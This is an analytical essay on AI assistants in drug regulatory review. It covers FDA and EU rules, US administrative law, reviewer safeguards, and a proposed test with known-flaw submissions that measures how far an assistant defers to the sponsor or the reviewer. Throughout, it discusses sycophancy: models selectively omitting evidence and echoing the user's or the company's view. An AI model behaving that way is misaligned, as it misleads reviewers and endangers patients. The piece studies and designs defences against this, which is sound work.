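Most official documents on AI and medicines concern companies, not regulators. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for a sponsor to show that an AI model's output is credible enough for a particular use, such as predicting which patients will respond to a drug. The higher the risk, the more evidence the sponsor needs. The guidance does not cover drafting a submission, according to slides from a meeting with the FDA published by CTTI (2025), a clinical trials initiative. In January 2026, EMA and the FDA published ten joint principles for AI that companies use to generate and monitor evidence (EMA, 2026).

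Neither document therefore governs a company's model that writes the Clinical Overview, or a regulator's model that summarises it. The FDA could address the second case by applying its own seven steps to Elsa. It would have to define the use, such as summarising liver injuries for a safety review, judge how much a wrong summary would matter, and publish the evidence that the tool is good enough. The FDA would ask the same of a sponsor that used AI to classify those injuries.

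The EU's AI Act binds public authorities, and since February 2025 it has required medicines agencies to ensure that staff who use AI understand it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act as adopted in 2024 lists these by area, including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Assessing a medicine is not on the list. The nearest entries cover systems that decide who receives public benefits and systems that help judges research facts and law. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also count as high-risk, but that provision would not apply to an assessor's drafting tool.

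Virgolin and colleagues place a system that only structures or deduplicates information outside the high-risk class, even in a listed area. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, set new deadlines and added some prohibitions, but there is no sign that it made drug assessment high-risk. The voluntary principles of 2024 therefore remain the main European rules on how an assessor should use a language model.

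### What US courts require of the FDA's reasons

American administrative law sets a standard for the reasoning in AI drafts, though it has no rules specific to them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can overturn an agency decision that is arbitrary or capricious. The Supreme Court explained this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. It fails the test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives a reason that contradicts the evidence. Courts also judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it with new ones later.

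A safety review that blamed the statin without mentioning that the patient recovered while still taking it might well fail this test, but a court would seldom hear about the omission. Judges give agencies wide latitude on scientific questions, and the case report form that contradicts the review is confidential.

Companies can also challenge FDA decisions in court more easily than patients can. A sponsor whose drug the FDA refuses has an obvious injury and can sue, but someone who thinks the FDA wrongly approved a drug often cannot. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that doctors who opposed the agency's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone could not sue, because they had not shown that those decisions injured them. A company would therefore have both the motive and the right to expose an error by an assistant that wrongly turned a reviewer against its drug, but probably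 nobody outside the agency would have both if the assistant wrongly accepted the company's explanation.

### Working practices

Because the rules are so general, much depends on how reviewers and their managers organise the work. Six practices could reduce deference, but none has been trialled in drug review, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

The most direct safeguard is for reviewers to read the key data before opening the assistant's summary. No regulator seems to require this, though the FDA instructed reviewers in its old safety guidance to consult case report forms for important events. The best support comes from the breast-screening study in which readers missed more cancers when an AI tool had failed to mark them. A reviewer who has already noted that the antibiotic came after the liver injury will still know this if a draft omits it. But the screening study did not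 test this sequence, and people may still change a correct first opinion when a machine disagrees. Reviewers should therefore write down their initial view so that any change is visible.

EMA's advice on biased prompts supports asking neutral questions, as do many experiments in which a user's stated opinion changed the model's answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) helps explain the harm with an experiment in which people tried to work out a hidden rule from examples supplied by a model. An ordinary GPT model behaved much like one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and the 105 people who used it became more confident by an average of 5.4 points. The examples were all valid, but the model left out those that would have shown a guess to be too narrow. A drug reviewer could similarly read a page of true statements and become more confident in a wrong conclusion.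 Neutral wording addresses only part of the problem, because it removes the reviewer's opinion from the request but leaves the sponsor's opinion in the file.

Asking for separate briefs for and against a conclusion directly addresses the omission. The FDA and the sponsor have long done something similar, normally writing separate briefing documents for an advisory committee. The evidence for doing this with AI is indirect. Models chose somewhat better between two answers when given both side by side than when a user presented one as a rebuttal. But a model told to argue against a sound explanation will still produce an argument. The paracetamol overdose does explain the first liver injury, for example, and a page arguing otherwise would waste time and might mislead. Each brief should therefore cite the patient's record for every claim, and the model should be allowed to state that the case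 is weak.

Links from each statement to the source table would make checking faster, and EMA's advice on quotations and the FDA's forced citations are steps toward this. The technology is still imprecise. In the AI Act experiment, GPT-5.5 with web search cited 99 percent of the articles and annexes that the experts expected, but only 90 percent when the citation also had to identify the right paragraph. It also added nearly one unexpected reference for every expected one. The equivalent errors in a drug file would be linking to the wrong table in the right study report and adding a link that the reviewer did not need. Links should lead to patient data wherever possible, since a link to the sponsor's Overview shows only that the sponsor made the claim. EMA's preference for pre-filled tables over pre-filled text follows the same logic.

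Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who now works for Parexel, which runs trials for drug companies, advocates disclosing AI use in published reviews. Fakhouri told BioPharma Dive that companies should know how reviewers use AI, partly so they can label their data to suit the reviewer's assistant. Disclosure would certainly benefit sponsors, but it would also benefit everyone else. If each published review listed the sections in which AI had summarised evidence or drafted conclusions, researchers could compare those sections with later safety problems. There is no evidence that disclosure makes an individual review more accurate, and a vague line such as "AI tools assisted in preparing this document" would be nearly useless.

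Preserving dissent has the strongest legal basis. For drugs with a new active ingredient, US law requires the FDA to publish a summary review that notes disagreements within the team and how officials resolved them. The same law bars managers from altering a scientific review once it is final. Written dissent mattered in the aducanumab case, where the advisory committee relied heavily on the statistician's objections. Nobody altered the statistician's review, but it still ended up in the last appendix, so protecting a document does not ensure that it is prominent. An agency could instruct its AI assistant to name every reviewer who disagreed, with the main reason, in any summary of a file. Searching all final reviews for words such as "disagree" and "insufficient" would help the assistant find these reviewers.

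### The cost in time

Regulators adopted these tools to save time, but checking reduces the saving. In the European pilot, most assessors thought that verifying and correcting the companies' text had used up the expected saving.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant drafts a safety section with 60 factual statements. If each has a precise link and takes three minutes to check, the reviewer needs three hours. If the links lead only to long documents and each check takes ten minutes, the reviewer needs ten hours. Reading 40 case report forms at 15 minutes each takes another ten hours, and comparing briefs for and against the main conclusion takes one. The total is 14 hours with precise links and 21 without.

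In Makary's anecdote, Elsa cut a task from two or three days to six minutes, saving 16 to 24 working hours. The checks would take 14 hours, which is most of that saving. But a careful reviewer without an assistant would also read the 40 forms, so the assistant accounts for only four of those hours, a modest addition to a review that lasts at least six months.

Checking a random sample would be quicker but unreliable. If three of the 60 statements repeat an unsupported explanation and the reviewer checks 12 at random, the chance of missing all three is

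(48 × 47 × 46) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 0.51.

Reviewers would do better to check every statement about what caused an injury and leave most statements about doses and patient numbers unchecked, as EMA's advice to match scrutiny to risk also implies. Managers who want this practice to continue during busy periods would have to schedule time for it, because reviewers under a deadline will otherwise drop a step that nobody sees.

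### A test with known flaws

Regulators could measure deference directly with old submissions whose flaws they now know. Suppose an agency picks 100 of them, each containing one serious flaw, such as a liver injury that the sponsor wrongly blamed on another medicine. The assistant reviews each file in three versions, starting a new conversation each time:

- The neutral version contains the patient data and a plain description of the event, without anyone's opinion on the cause.
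- The sponsor version adds the company's explanation.
- The reviewer version is the neutral one again, with a request in which the reviewer leans towards approval.

Suppose the assistant flags 70 of 100 flaws in the neutral version, 45 in the sponsor version and 50 in the reviewer version. Deference to the sponsor then lowers the detection rate by 70 − 45 = 25 percentage points, and deference to the reviewer lowers it by 70 − 50 = 20. The assistant misses 30 flaws even in the neutral version because it lacks the ability to find them, so making it more independent would not help.

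The versions must differ only in the opinion. If the sponsor's explanation mentions a paracetamol overdose, the neutral version must also include the record of the overdose, or the assistant would be right to change its answer. Small differences in wording also matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines two confounds in a well-known sycophancy test, using versions of a challenge that differ in whether the user names an answer, demands a concise reply or adds exclamation marks. The agency should keep the length, tone and requested format constant, and let the assistant write a full reply.

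It should also count changes in both directions, as *Room to Reconsider* recommends. Say that 30 flaws disappear when the assistant sees the sponsor's explanation, but five new ones appear because the explanation was so weak that it drew attention to the problem. With *b* = 30 losses, *c* = 5 gains and *n* = 100 files, the standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = √(35 − 6.25) / 100 ≈ 5.4 points.

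The estimated loss from deference to the sponsor is 25 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to 36. A hundred files are enough to show that the assistant defers, but not that it defers more to the sponsor than to the reviewer, because the difference between 25 points for the sponsor and 20 for the reviewer could easily be due to chance.

Counting flaws alone would reward a useless assistant. One that flagged every explanation in every file would find all 100 flaws in all three versions and show no deference at all. The agency therefore needs a second set of 100 files in which the sponsor's explanation was correct, and should add a fourth version in which the reviewer leans towards refusal. The results might look like this:

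| Version | Flaws flagged, of 100 | Correct explanations wrongly flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 | 20 |
| Sponsor's explanation added | 45 | 5 |
| Reviewer leans towards approval | 50 | 8 |
| Reviewer leans towards refusal | 78 | 45 |

The assistant is simply agreeing with the reviewer who already dislikes the drug. It identifies the most flaws for this reviewer, but it also objects to nearly half of the correct explanations (last column).

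How much deference an agency can tolerate also depends on false alarms. In this example, showing the assistant the sponsor's opinion hides 25 flaws per 100 wrong explanations but prevents 15 false alarms per 100 correct ones. Suppose that one explanation in ten is wrong in real submissions. Among 1,000 explanations, hiding the sponsor's opinion would then reveal 25 more flaws in the 100 wrong ones and produce 135 more false alarms in the 900 correct ones. If a reviewer needs half an hour to dismiss each false alarm, this adds 67.5 hours of work, or 2.7 hours per extra flaw found. That time is worth spending to catch a missed liver injury but not a misprinted date, so the agency might hide the sponsor's opinions only in sections on serious harm.

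The test has practical problems. Current models may remember how famous drugs turned out, so the agency would have to change names and figures. The test also relies on known flaws, which may be easier to find than those nobody has found yet. Preparing the files would take the most work. If an expert needed one day per file, the two sets would take one reviewer about a year. Grading would take less work. Virgolin and colleagues had a model mark each answer against a short list of expert-written criteria, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

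Once the files exist, the agency can reuse them whenever it changes the model, the search step or the standing instructions. It could also give some drafts to reviewers and count how many of the missing flaws they catch, since an assistant's deference matters most when its readers have stopped checking. The FDA holds decades of submissions and already has an automated system for testing models, so it is probably best placed to start. Publishing only the four pairs of totals would not reveal any company's secrets.
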